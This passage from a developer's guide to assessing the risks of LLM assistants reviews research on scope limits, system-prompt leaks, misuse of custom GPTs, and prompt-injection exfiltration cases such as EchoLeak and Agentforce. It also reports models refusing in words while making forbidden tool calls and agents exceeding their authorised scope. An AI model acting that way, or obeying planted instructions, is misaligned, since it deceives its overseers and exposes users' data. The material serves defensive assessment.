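Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to their tasks very well. Llama-3.1, the smallest model in the table, answered nearly all the disguised questions and three quarters of the plain ones. Size alone wasn't enough, since the much larger Qwen-3 also answered most of the disguised questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite problem, refusing most disguised questions but hardly any plain ones, and the researchers don't explain why. A developer who skipped the plain questions as too easy would have missed this.

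Settings also affected scores. Letting the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 reason before answering raised its score from 65.10 to 88.64, but the same change lowered the 32-billion version's score from 71.61 to 34.17.

The separate rates are more useful to a shop than the combined score. Suppose that, of 10,000 visitors to configuration A, 9,800 ask in-scope questions, 180 ask plainly out-of-scope ones and 20 ask disguised out-of-scope ones. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would refuse about 93 in-scope questions and answer about 10 out-of-scope ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would refuse about 514 in-scope questions and answer fewer than one out-of-scope one. A shop that loses little from an off-topic answer might well prefer GPT-5, although its combined score is eight points lower.

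An off-topic answer in this test was also harmless, since it only solved an exam question. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers forbidden but harmless questions isn't reliably staying within its limits, and may fail in more serious ways too. That is possible, but their test doesn't show it. Developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, so a model might help with chemistry homework and still refuse to help with a crime. A shop should write its own out-of-scope questions, starting with those that could draw the answers most damaging to it, such as promises of compensation or medical advice about a food supplement.

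### After the first off-topic answer

A test that starts a new conversation for every question can overestimate how reliably a model stays within its limits. Lei and colleagues tested five open-weight models set up as the human resources assistant. They first gave each model a disguised question of a kind it was likely to answer, then asked more out-of-scope questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99% for plain questions and from 68.92% to 2.79% for disguised ones. Two of the five models still refused nearly all the plain questions, but refusals of disguised questions fell by 25 to 66 percentage points in all five. One likely reason is that the earlier answer stays in the model's input and serves as an example to follow.

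Results can also differ widely between assistants that run on the same model. Before the first off-topic answer, Llama-3.3 refused 68.92% of disguised questions as the human resources assistant, but its average across all 21 assistants was 4.21%. A model's published average is therefore a poor guide to how any one product will perform.

Reminders helped some models a lot. When software added a line after each user message telling the model to focus on its system prompt, Llama-3.3's score rose from about 54 to 95. But the same line made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%, and its score fell. Another reminder, which told the model to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions from 63% to 75%. Reminders are also instructions that limit the model, so they need the same testing as the system prompt.

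### Results for newer models

Most of these models are now old. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 499 cases where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models obeyed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, while the weakest of the 12 models reported in detail did so 60.4% of the time.

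Models were best at obeying limits on topics and opinions, the kind that configuration A depends on, doing so 93.8% of the time. They obeyed instructions to stay within a permitted topic 97.1% of the time. They obeyed bans on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but only 53.2% of the time when the system prompt told them to make no tool calls at all. Testing what an assistant will say therefore can't replace testing what it will do. GPT 5.4 obeyed every limit on tools, so the problem isn't universal, but a developer who wants an assistant to use no tools should not supply any.

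The wording of the system prompt made a large difference to compliance. Average compliance was 78.3% when the prompt simply stated the rule and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance fell to 85.0% with a third version that also prescribed the exact refusal, although some of those failures may have been refusals in the wrong words. Users who asked openly for something forbidden succeeded slightly less often than users who asked indirectly.

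McCauley and colleagues gave each model only one user message per test. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, a 2026 study, put models under pressure over several turns and counted how often they broke a constraint that they could still recall correctly. When a Claude Opus model judged the results, GPT-5.4 broke such constraints in 7.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75.0%. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the figures were 42.1% and 98.7%. This large disagreement makes the exact rates hard to trust, and gives developers a reason to decide what counts as a breach before testing and to have people check a sample of the judgements. McCauley and colleagues had people check 300 responses, and their automatic judge agreed with the human verdict on all of them.

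Some models don't reliably prioritize the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions about formatting and style. Some models mostly followed the system prompt, some mostly followed the user, and others showed no preference for either source. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had more influence on larger models.

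Another weakness of long system prompts is that a model may not follow every rule in them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as which words to use and how many paragraphs to write. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a response that obeyed all of them. The models may still have obeyed most of them. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses. But if one of the 80 rules protects customers' data, the developer needs to test that rule separately, with the other 79 in place.

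### Misusing custom GPTs

All these tests used assistants that researchers had set up themselves. Ogundoyin and colleagues instead tested published products, sending seven kinds of misuse request to custom GPTs in OpenAI's store. They collected 14,904 GPTs, but their reported counts add up to only 4,648 tested ones, so their percentages seem to describe that smaller group. They also sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's general models.

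| Misuse test | Custom GPTs that failed | General models that failed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving dangerous instructions in a role-play | 96.5% | 4 |
| Revealing the builder's instructions | 92.9% | 0 |
| Writing a phishing email | 91.2% | 0 |
| Writing a message that tricks someone into giving up a password | 80.1% | 0 |
| Writing code that secretly records keystrokes | 69.5% | 2 |
| Naming piracy websites in response to reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 |
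| Adopting a persona with no rules | 6.0% | 1 |

Of the 4,248 tested GPTs in the store's seven named categories, only 20 passed all seven tests. About 31% failed six, and 2.5% failed all seven.

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customising a model can weaken its protections. The phishing test seems to support this, since none of the eight general models wrote the email and 91% of the custom GPTs did. But it doesn't prove it, because the custom GPTs may have run on a different model. The researchers asked the 114 GPTs that had failed every test which model they ran on, and 81 named GPT-4-turbo, which wasn't among the eight, though models are often wrong about their own version. A fair test would send the same requests many times to one model, with and without each GPT's instructions.

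Even if customisation weakens protections, the additional harm may be small. Someone who wants a phishing email can reword the request, try another model or one of the thousands of other GPTs in the store, or write the email without help. The study doesn't measure how much easier a particular GPT makes the crime, which is what matters for public safety. The company that published the GPT still has a reason to care, because a screenshot of its assistant writing a scam could embarrass it.

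The study shows that giving a GPT a narrow purpose doesn't remove the model's other abilities. In the Lifestyle category, which includes wellbeing and hobbies, 69% of GPTs wrote the keystroke-recording code. The study is weaker evidence on whether GPTs follow instructions to stay on task, because many builders may never have told their GPTs to refuse unrelated requests, in which case writing the code broke no instruction.

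Leaked instructions are a risk specific to customised products, because only they contain the builder's text. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) extracted the instructions of popular GPTs in over 80% of attempts. They also obtained the contents of builders' own tools and knowledge files in every case they tried. Adding protective wording to rebuilt copies of some GPTs reduced leaks, but a builder should still assume that a determined user can read the system prompt, including any discount codes and the exact wording of every limit.

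### A role is not a restriction

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as "helpful assistant for a shoe shop", and this alone might keep the model to its subject. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, studied how far such roles affect a model's answers. They gave two small models six occupational roles, including a lawyer, two kinds of professor and a cashier, and asked 90 questions in each role, 15 about the role's own field and 75 about other fields. Another model judged whether each answer was coherent and fully in role.

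With Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the role was clear in 80.0% of answers inside its field but only 25.6% of answers outside it. Part of this gap is by design, because a lawyer's training needn't be obvious in an answer about cooking. The model's internal activity still carried a recognisable trace of the role on such questions, but the role had much less effect on what users would read. The role also faded over conversations of 30 turns, with its average rating on a scale from 0 to 3 falling from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five.

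Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't test whether their models refused anything, and larger models may stay in a role better. But a role describes how to answer and doesn't prohibit any subject. A human shop assistant, for example, can help a customer with a crossword. If the shop wants its assistant to refuse such questions, the developer has to include that instruction in the system prompt and test that it works.

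### What developers say about their own limits

People who build these systems know that instructions can fail. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who worked on agents for customer support, information technology and other purposes. They typically used prompts to define what an agent should and shouldn't do, including which users' permissions to respect and what information to withhold from outside tools. Eight of the 35 mentioned the risk that their agents would violate these policies. One said that rules can be violated, "so the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints."

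Eight of the 35 developers mentioned the problem, but that share is not a failure rate. Estimating a failure rate requires tests such as *ScopeBench* (2026), which estimates that agents exceeded their authorised scope in 13.3% to 65.6% of runs, depending on the model. The interviews are more useful for showing how developers responded to the problem. Nine controlled which data and tools their agents could use. One of them described an agent that could never use a confidential sales database and Google Search together. Seven required users to confirm or revise certain actions, and fifteen replaced some of the agent's choices with fixed workflows or restricted forms of output. Fourteen added checks on the agent's work, often by a second model.

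Many of these measures enforce limits that would otherwise only be instructions to the model. However, twelve developers said that reducing risk made their agents less capable, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering work. These drawbacks may explain why some limits remain only in the prompt, where adding a sentence takes almost no work.

### What to assume from a system prompt alone

An assessor who has seen only the system prompt knows what the developer wanted. If the prompt states a limit explicitly and the model is a strong recent one, the assessor can reasonably expect most ordinary users to get on-topic answers. Estimating how often this happens requires testing the actual product, because the rate varies so much with the model, the wording and the length of the conversation. Each new model version needs a new test.

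The assessor should also assume that some users will get past the prompt's limits. Whether this is acceptable depends on what they can then do. McCauley and colleagues found that models obeyed limits on how they could use a permitted tool, such as whom to contact, 91.5% of the time on average. If 20 people in 10,000 conversations tried to make configuration C email a customer's order details to a stranger, an average of 1.7 would succeed at that rate. At $500 each, the expected harm would be $850. If configuration A failed just as often when 20 visitors asked for homework help, the shop would lose almost nothing.

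For a harm that the shop couldn't tolerate even once, the assessor should do the calculation as if the instruction weren't there. If the result is unacceptable, the shop should either add an enforced limit or remove the tool or data that makes the harm possible.

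## Judging what each added tool changes

Adding refunds and email turns the shop's configuration B into configuration C. A new tool can cause harm directly and can make existing tools more dangerous. It may also change how the model responds to its user. In several experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out when they had tools.

### Questions to ask about one tool

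An assessor can ask six questions about any tool, in this order:

1. Does it read or act? A tool that only reads can't issue a wrongful refund. It can still send something out, because fetching a web page means sending a request to the page's address.
2. Is it narrow or general? A developer can list everything an order lookup might do, but nobody can do that for a browser.
3. Can anyone undo its effects? Staff can delete a draft email but can't recall a sent one. Showing private data to the wrong person is permanent too, even if the tool that fetched the data changed nothing.
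4. What hostile text can it let in? An order lookup returns notes that customers typed, and a browser returns whatever is on the page.
5. What data can leave through it? This can include anything in the model's input, such as results from other tools.
6. Whose credentials does it use? With the customer's login, an order lookup reaches one customer's orders. With the shop's administrator account, the same lookup might reach everyone's.

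The first two answers show how much work the others will take. The table answers all six for four of the shop's tools.

| | Order lookup (B, C) | Refund (C) | Email (C) | Browser (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or acts | Reads | Acts | Acts | Both |
| Breadth | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow, but reaches any address | General |
| Undoing its effects | Impossible if the wrong person sees an order | Difficult once the customer has the money | Impossible | Depends on the website |
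| Hostile text it lets in | Notes that customers typed | None | None, because it only sends | Any web page |
| Data that can leave | Order details, to whoever is logged in | Almost none | Anything in the model's input, to anyone | Anything in the model's input, to any website |
| Credentials | The customer's login | The shop's payment account, capped at $50 per order | The shop's email account | Logins to the shop's accounts |

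Credentials are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in a tool's description. Many tools log in with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens from the Drift chat integration, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft. Anyone who steals a token can use its permissions directly, without manipulating a model, so even a simple chat product can expose everything its tokens give access to.

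OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the task at hand and stay out of the model's input. It also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel tokens it has already received. The shop therefore needs a way to revoke C's access as well as a way to switch C off.

The guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything it could read, every action it could take and everywhere it could send data. The *effective blast radius* is how much damage it could still cause with every enforced limit working. The *maximum completed effect* is the worst thing it could finish before it needs approval from a person or a separate check to continue. For C, that might be a stranger receiving a customer's order details, or a $50 refund on each of the customer's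 orders. For D, it might be a purchase as large as the shop's accounts allow.

An action can also be within a tool's limits but outside the agent's task. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The tool's limits may allow the vendor and the amount, so the agent could pay, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody had asked the agent to sign. D could make a similar unrequested commitment to a supplier. An assessor should therefore ask what commitments a tool lets the agent make on the owner's behalf, as well as how much it lets the agent spend.

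### Why combinations matter more than counts

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three properties that together are enough for an attacker to steal data by prompt injection:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

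If an assistant can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out, an instruction planted in that content can make the model collect private data and send it to the attacker. If any of these three abilities is missing, this kind of theft fails, because the attacker has no data to take, no way to instruct the model or no route for getting the data out.

The number of tools matters much less than what they can do together. Fifty tools that read public web pages can't leak a customer's address if the system has no access to it. But a single GitHub connector had all three properties: it could read public issue reports, which anyone can write, it could read private code, and it could publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

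Comparing every pair of tools in the Codex session described earlier would take 26,796 checks. An assessor can instead label each of the 232 tool interfaces with whichever of the three properties it has, then see whether the whole set covers all three. This works because the tools share the model's input, so one tool can send out what another has brought in. However, the labels won't reveal every dangerous combination. OpenAI gives the example of a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer, which can bypass the developer's controls on other tools when combined with unrestricted network access.

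The assessor also has to label the tools that users add. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Even if each vendor has secured its own product, no vendor can check every combination its customers assemble.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

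- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside the conversation or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without supervision, such as a person's approval. It illustrates the choices with an email assistant that a spam message could hijack. The developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real data. The assistant could also keep access to the whole inbox but send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person checks the draft.

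Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's route. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens them. Any planted instruction it had picked up would still be in its input, but the agent could no longer send the data out.

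Willison's third property covers only sending data out, whereas Meta's also covers changing things, so Meta's rule addresses more kinds of harm. But it still permits some dangerous pairs of properties. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, if the shop gave configuration A a tool that lets any visitor reserve stock, A would have only two of Meta's properties, but a malicious visitor could reserve everything and stop real customers from buying.

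Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in its answers. The medicine chatbot discussed earlier easily passes both rules because it has no private data or tools, but it could still injure someone.

### The two rules applied to the shop

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Visitors' messages | Customers' messages and order notes | The same as B | Web pages, incoming email, helpers' reports |
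| Private data | None | One customer's orders | One customer's orders | Whatever the shop's accounts hold |
| Route for sending data to an outsider | None, if the chat window loads nothing from other sites | None, on the same condition | Email to any address | Email, browser, code |
| Power to change things | None | None | Refunds, emails | Almost anything the accounts allow |
| Willison's properties | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
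| Meta's properties | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The email tool gives C the last part of Willison's combination. If the developer let the tool send only to the address on the customer's account, C would no longer have an obvious way to reach a stranger. But C would still have all three of Meta's properties, because it can issue refunds while it has customers' text and order data in its input. Staff can interrupt C's refunds but don't have to approve them, so C would still break Meta's rule.

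Requiring approval for every refund may be excessive when each one is capped at $50, since Meta designed its rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection. In the expected-harm sum, wrongful refunds cost C $800 per 10,000 conversations. Even if staff caught all of them, approval would be worthwhile for the shop only if it cost less than that.

D is much harder to fix. Removing its email tool wouldn't be enough, because its browser can bring in hostile text and send data out. The owner could instead split the work between two sessions. One would have no logins and would research suppliers on the web. The other would have the logins and outgoing email but read nothing written by outsiders.

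D's long-term memory could defeat this arrangement, because a planted instruction saved as a note in the first session could reach the model in the second. The owner would have to keep the two sessions' memories separate, or let only simple data, such as a product number and a price, pass between them. This would make D safer, but D could no longer read a supplier's email and reply in the same session, which is one of the jobs the owner wanted it to do.

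### How products with modest jobs leaked data

In June 2025, Willison listed 17 cases in which people had found this kind of leak in real products. One was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak. Copilot needs access to a great deal of private data, even for the modest-sounding job of helping office workers with their own documents and email. Companies had promptly fixed almost all the flaws, usually by closing the route through which data left.

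Later cases help check the entries in the shop's table. In September 2025, Willison described a flaw that Noma Security had found in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Sales staff could ask the agent about people who had filled in a public contact form. Text planted in the form could make the agent's answer leak the email addresses of other potential customers. The agent didn't need an email tool, because its answer could include an image, and loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it.

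Salesforce enforced a limit on where images could come from, but its list of trusted sites included an expired web domain. The researchers registered the domain and received the data. Salesforce then corrected the list and added further restrictions on outgoing links.

Configuration B resembles this product because both read records containing other people's text and display an answer. If B's chat window can load images from other websites, B has all three of Willison's properties, even though its only tool is a lookup. An assessor therefore has to inspect the chat window as well as the tool list.

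A reading tool caused a similar problem in the Claude chat app, which could remember facts from earlier conversations and fetch web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic restricted the fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed it.

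The third case affects the proposed fix for C. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Even though the user was already entitled to see the data, opening one of these emails could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files, because the emails could contain images from outside servers. If the shop restricts C's emails to the customer's own address, it should also make C send plain text without images.

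Security researchers demonstrated all three of these leaks, so the cases show what attackers could have done, not how often real attacks succeeded. They also suggest that the best property to remove is the ability to send data out. Willison considers it by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which became available on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Attackers can still plant text that makes an answer wrong, but they have fewer ways to get data out.

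Better models and automatic checks also help. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in its auto mode, which screens actions instead of repeatedly asking the user for permission. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded. This is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 240. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

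### The same model in a chat and as an agent

Prompt injection comes from an outsider, but the person giving the agent its work may also ask for something harmful, and a model might respond differently to that request when it has tools. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers on agents and security in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They classified about half of the attacks as specific to agents. About two in five either work just as well on the model alone or become stronger when the model runs inside agent software.

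In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, first in a chat and then as a web agent. The model refused every request in the chat. As an agent working on imitation websites, it completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs.

The researchers then added the parts of the agent to the chat model one at a time and counted clear refusals.

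| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chat | 100% |
| Chat with a list of browser actions | 100% |
| Chat with the user's request repeated in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| The same, with browser actions planned all at once | 83.3% |
| The same, with browser actions chosen one at a time | 73.3% |
| Full agent, which also receives web pages and a record of its earlier actions | 53.3% |

The list of actions had no effect by itself. Refusals fell when the software put the user's request in the system prompt, and fell further when the model chose one step at a time and received a growing record of its work. The researchers suggest that a model may not recognise a harmful plan when it considers each step separately. They also found that the agent refused more often when the software passed on the user's exact words instead of a paraphrase, although it completed just as many harmful tasks.

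Each set-up had only 30 runs, and the first drop in the table represents just two of them, so the contribution of each part is very uncertain. The overall difference between chat and agent is much larger. On real websites, the agent gave a clear refusal only 10% of the time but completed just 3.3% of the harmful tasks, probably because real pages were too complicated for it. Today's agents handle real websites much better, so developers shouldn't rely on that difficulty for protection.

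*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an earlier test, BrowserART, with an even larger difference. A browser agent running on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in a chat. But people had reworded the requests for the agent, so the result reflects both the tools and the new wording.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for coding agents in *Breaking the Code*. They asked seven models directly for malicious programs, with and without the agent software. The share of requests that produced harmful code was higher with the agent software for six of the seven. For the smallest model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 35.0% to 72.5%. On average, each model's rate with the agent software was 1.6 times its rate without it. The average rate rose less steeply, from about 31% to 45%, because some models started from low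 rates.

The researchers found one cause in the agents' logs. When a model refused at first, the software automatically told it to continue. The model then often reinterpreted the task as writing educational or demonstration code, and expanded that code into a working program over later steps. A developer can at least remove the automatic prompt by making the software end the task when the model refuses.

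GPT-4.1's rate fell instead, from 34% to 15%. The model often asked for clarification, and the automated test had nobody to answer, so the agent never wrote the code. In a real product, a user would probably have replied, so the lower rate doesn't show that the agent software made GPT-4.1 safer.

Material an agent reads can also make a harmful request look routine. When the agents started with an empty folder, Saha and colleagues obtained harmful code in 58% of cases on average. The rate rose to 71% when the folder contained one unfinished malicious file, and to 74% when it contained a whole unfinished project. The researchers attribute the increase to the task looking like ordinary code completion. An instruction to check the request and the folder for possible harm before starting reduced compliance by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of five models, but hardly changed it in the fifth.

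### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked as assistants in six fields, such as finance and law, with simulated tools that returned made-up private data. The researchers analysed 17,420 runs, most of which contained a request for something forbidden. Software recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final reply refused the request.

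This design measures whether a model's words match its actions. It doesn't compare a chat with an agent, because the models had tools in every run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7.2%. A monitor that read only GPT-5.2's replies would have missed most of these attempts.

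Some of the cases may be less alarming than they sound, because a model might fetch the data, identify it as private and then withhold it. In a real company, though, the query would already have reached the database, and the data would be in the model's input, where another tool could send it out.

System prompt instructions to check authorisation before calling a tool greatly reduced forbidden calls. In runs designed to elicit such calls, GPT-5.2 avoided them 31% of the time without the instructions and 73% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80% to 95%. Even with the instructions, the six models refused in text but made the tool call anyway in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with those instructions.

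The researchers also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced the share of runs in which private data appeared in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but didn't detectably reduce how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could have missed a small reduction in attempts. In one run, a Claude model identified an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." The software blocked the calls, but they would have succeeded in an otherwise identical system without it.

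### Whether a refusal in chat carries over

Gupta, Saha and colleagues compared chat with tool use in *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026). They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three versions, one for a chat without tools, one for an assistant with tools, and one for the same assistant with added pressure from the user. They then used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information.

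The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in the chat. If *R* is the number of those requests and *U* is the number of them that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools, then:

Divergence = *U* / *R*

Qwen3, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The table shows results without added pressure and lists each model's size in billions of parameters.

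| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, out of all harmful requests | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14) | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral (7) | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1 (70) | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R (7) | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

If the shop had tested Qwen3 only in a chat, it would expect the model to refuse about 15 of 20 harmful requests, but at these rates the model would make unsafe calls on about 11. The chat results would also be misleading for Llama-3.1, which refused about as often as Qwen3 in the chat but had less than half Qwen3's divergence.

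Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 11% with tools, so the results don't show that tools make every model more compliant overall. (The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.) The rate with tools was low mostly because Command R rarely used them, and every call it did make on a harmful request was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1, so it would probably have been a less useful assistant.

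Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern in larger models. With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of the runs with a forbidden request, which explains much of its lead. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An agent's safety score therefore means little unless we also know how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

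Safety training may explain part of the divergence. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that developers have mainly trained models to produce safe text, and that choosing a tool depends on a partly separate process that this training affects less. Their experiment couldn't test this because it observed only what the models did.

Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in their five models that distinguished harmful chat requests from harmless ones, and treated its strength as a refusal signal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. It also helped predict whether a model would make an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

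The researchers then restored the refusal signal to its chat level. This eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It eliminated 90% in Gemma 3, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The weaker signal is therefore at most part of the explanation, and strengthening it tends to make models avoid tools rather than use them more safely.

The study's chat prompts didn't mention tools, whereas the other versions named a specific one to use. A request to "use the patient record tool" may sound more like routine work than a general question about a patient's file, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of having the tool.

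The models are also small or old. None is close to the leading models of late 2026, and companies have replaced several that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, so the rates in these studies are poor estimates for a new product. The studies still give developers a good reason to test tool calls directly, because strong results in chat didn't guarantee safe actions in any of them.

### Testing a new tool

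The shop can run a small matched test before it launches C. The developer writes improper requests, such as one for a refund on an order that arrived safely, as customers would phrase them and without naming any tool. The developer then sends the assistant each request, word for word, several times with its tools switched off and several times with them on. This avoids the difference in wording that complicates Gupta and colleagues' results.

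The developer should score the assistant's tool calls from the software's logs, since the assistant's replies may not match what it did. The test should use simulated payment and email systems, so that a failure does no real harm, and include legitimate requests to check that the assistant still does its job. If an improper call succeeds, the developer can look for an enforced limit that would have stopped it, then repeat the test with that limit in place.

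A tool can also change after the shop has approved it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a connector change records it could previously only read. It recommends keeping new functions switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them. For B, such an update to the order lookup could let customers alter their orders, even though nobody at the shop decided to add a tool.

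## Judging what more autonomy changes

The shop could run configuration C in several ways without changing its tools. Staff could approve every refund and email in advance, watch the conversations and step in when something looked wrong, or just read a report the next morning. C could attempt the same wrong actions in each case, but fewer would take effect if somebody checked first. The probability in the expected-harm sum therefore has two parts:

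*p(a)* = *m(a)* × (1 − *c(a)*)

Here *m(a)* is the chance that the model attempts action *a* wrongly, and *c(a)* is the chance that a person stops it in time. C attempts 20 wrongful refunds of $40 each in 10,000 conversations. If staff approved refunds and caught 80% of the wrongful ones, four would go through and the cost would fall from $800 to $160. Removing approvals sets *c* to zero. It also tends to raise *m* in a long task, because nobody corrects mistakes before later steps build on them.

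### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An agent that fails one short task in ten would fail nearly two thirds of the long ones.

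Real errors are rarely independent, so agents with the same per-step reliability can have very different success rates on whole tasks. For example, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right on 100-step tasks will succeed at 99% of them if all its mistakes come from misunderstanding one task in 100. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every task, it will succeed at none. A developer therefore needs to measure success on whole tasks, at the length the agent will really work.

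Agents can also correct their own mistakes, but only if they find out about them quickly. An agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes moves from the first row of the table to the second. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with 20 teams that run agents, found that coding was a rare case where an agent can check its work quickly, by running its program and seeing whether the tests pass. A team whose agent prepared insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

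An uncorrected mistake can make the next one more likely. If D wrongly concludes that a supplier has closed, it might cancel an order, apologise to customers and buy the same goods elsewhere at a higher price. Each of these steps would be reasonable if the first conclusion were true. After a mistake, D takes an average of about five more steps before the next check if the owner checks its work every 10 steps, and about 50 if the owner checks every 100. Some of those 50 may be payments that nobody can recover.

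A person who directs each step also decides what a vague request means. Without that person, the agent has to ask or guess. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 harmless but incomplete requests, using simulated tools for banking, health records, door locks and other sensitive uses. In one example, the user asks for delivery access for Alice Smith, and an agent that doesn't check may give it to the wrong person.

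Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they lacked information or couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Helpfulness fell so little partly because most of the agents scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety improved most, but it quit 72% of the tasks. That may be right for requests chosen for their ambiguity, but an agent that stopped so often in everyday work would need somebody nearby to answer it. The smallest Llama model never quit when told that it must, so a developer has to test this instruction like any other.

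Long-term memory can carry a guess into later tasks. Suppose D guesses that a supplier accepts returns and saves the guess as a fact. Weeks later, it relies on that note to order 500 coats. Restarting D doesn't help, because the software puts the note back into the model's input. The owner could have the software store a source and date with every note, and have D confirm old notes before making large purchases.

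### Why frequent approvals weaken

Requiring a person to approve everything may be less safe than it seems, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations, C asks staff to approve 1,000 refunds, 20 of which are wrongful. An employee who approves every one without looking will be right 98% of the time and may never hear about the 20 mistakes.

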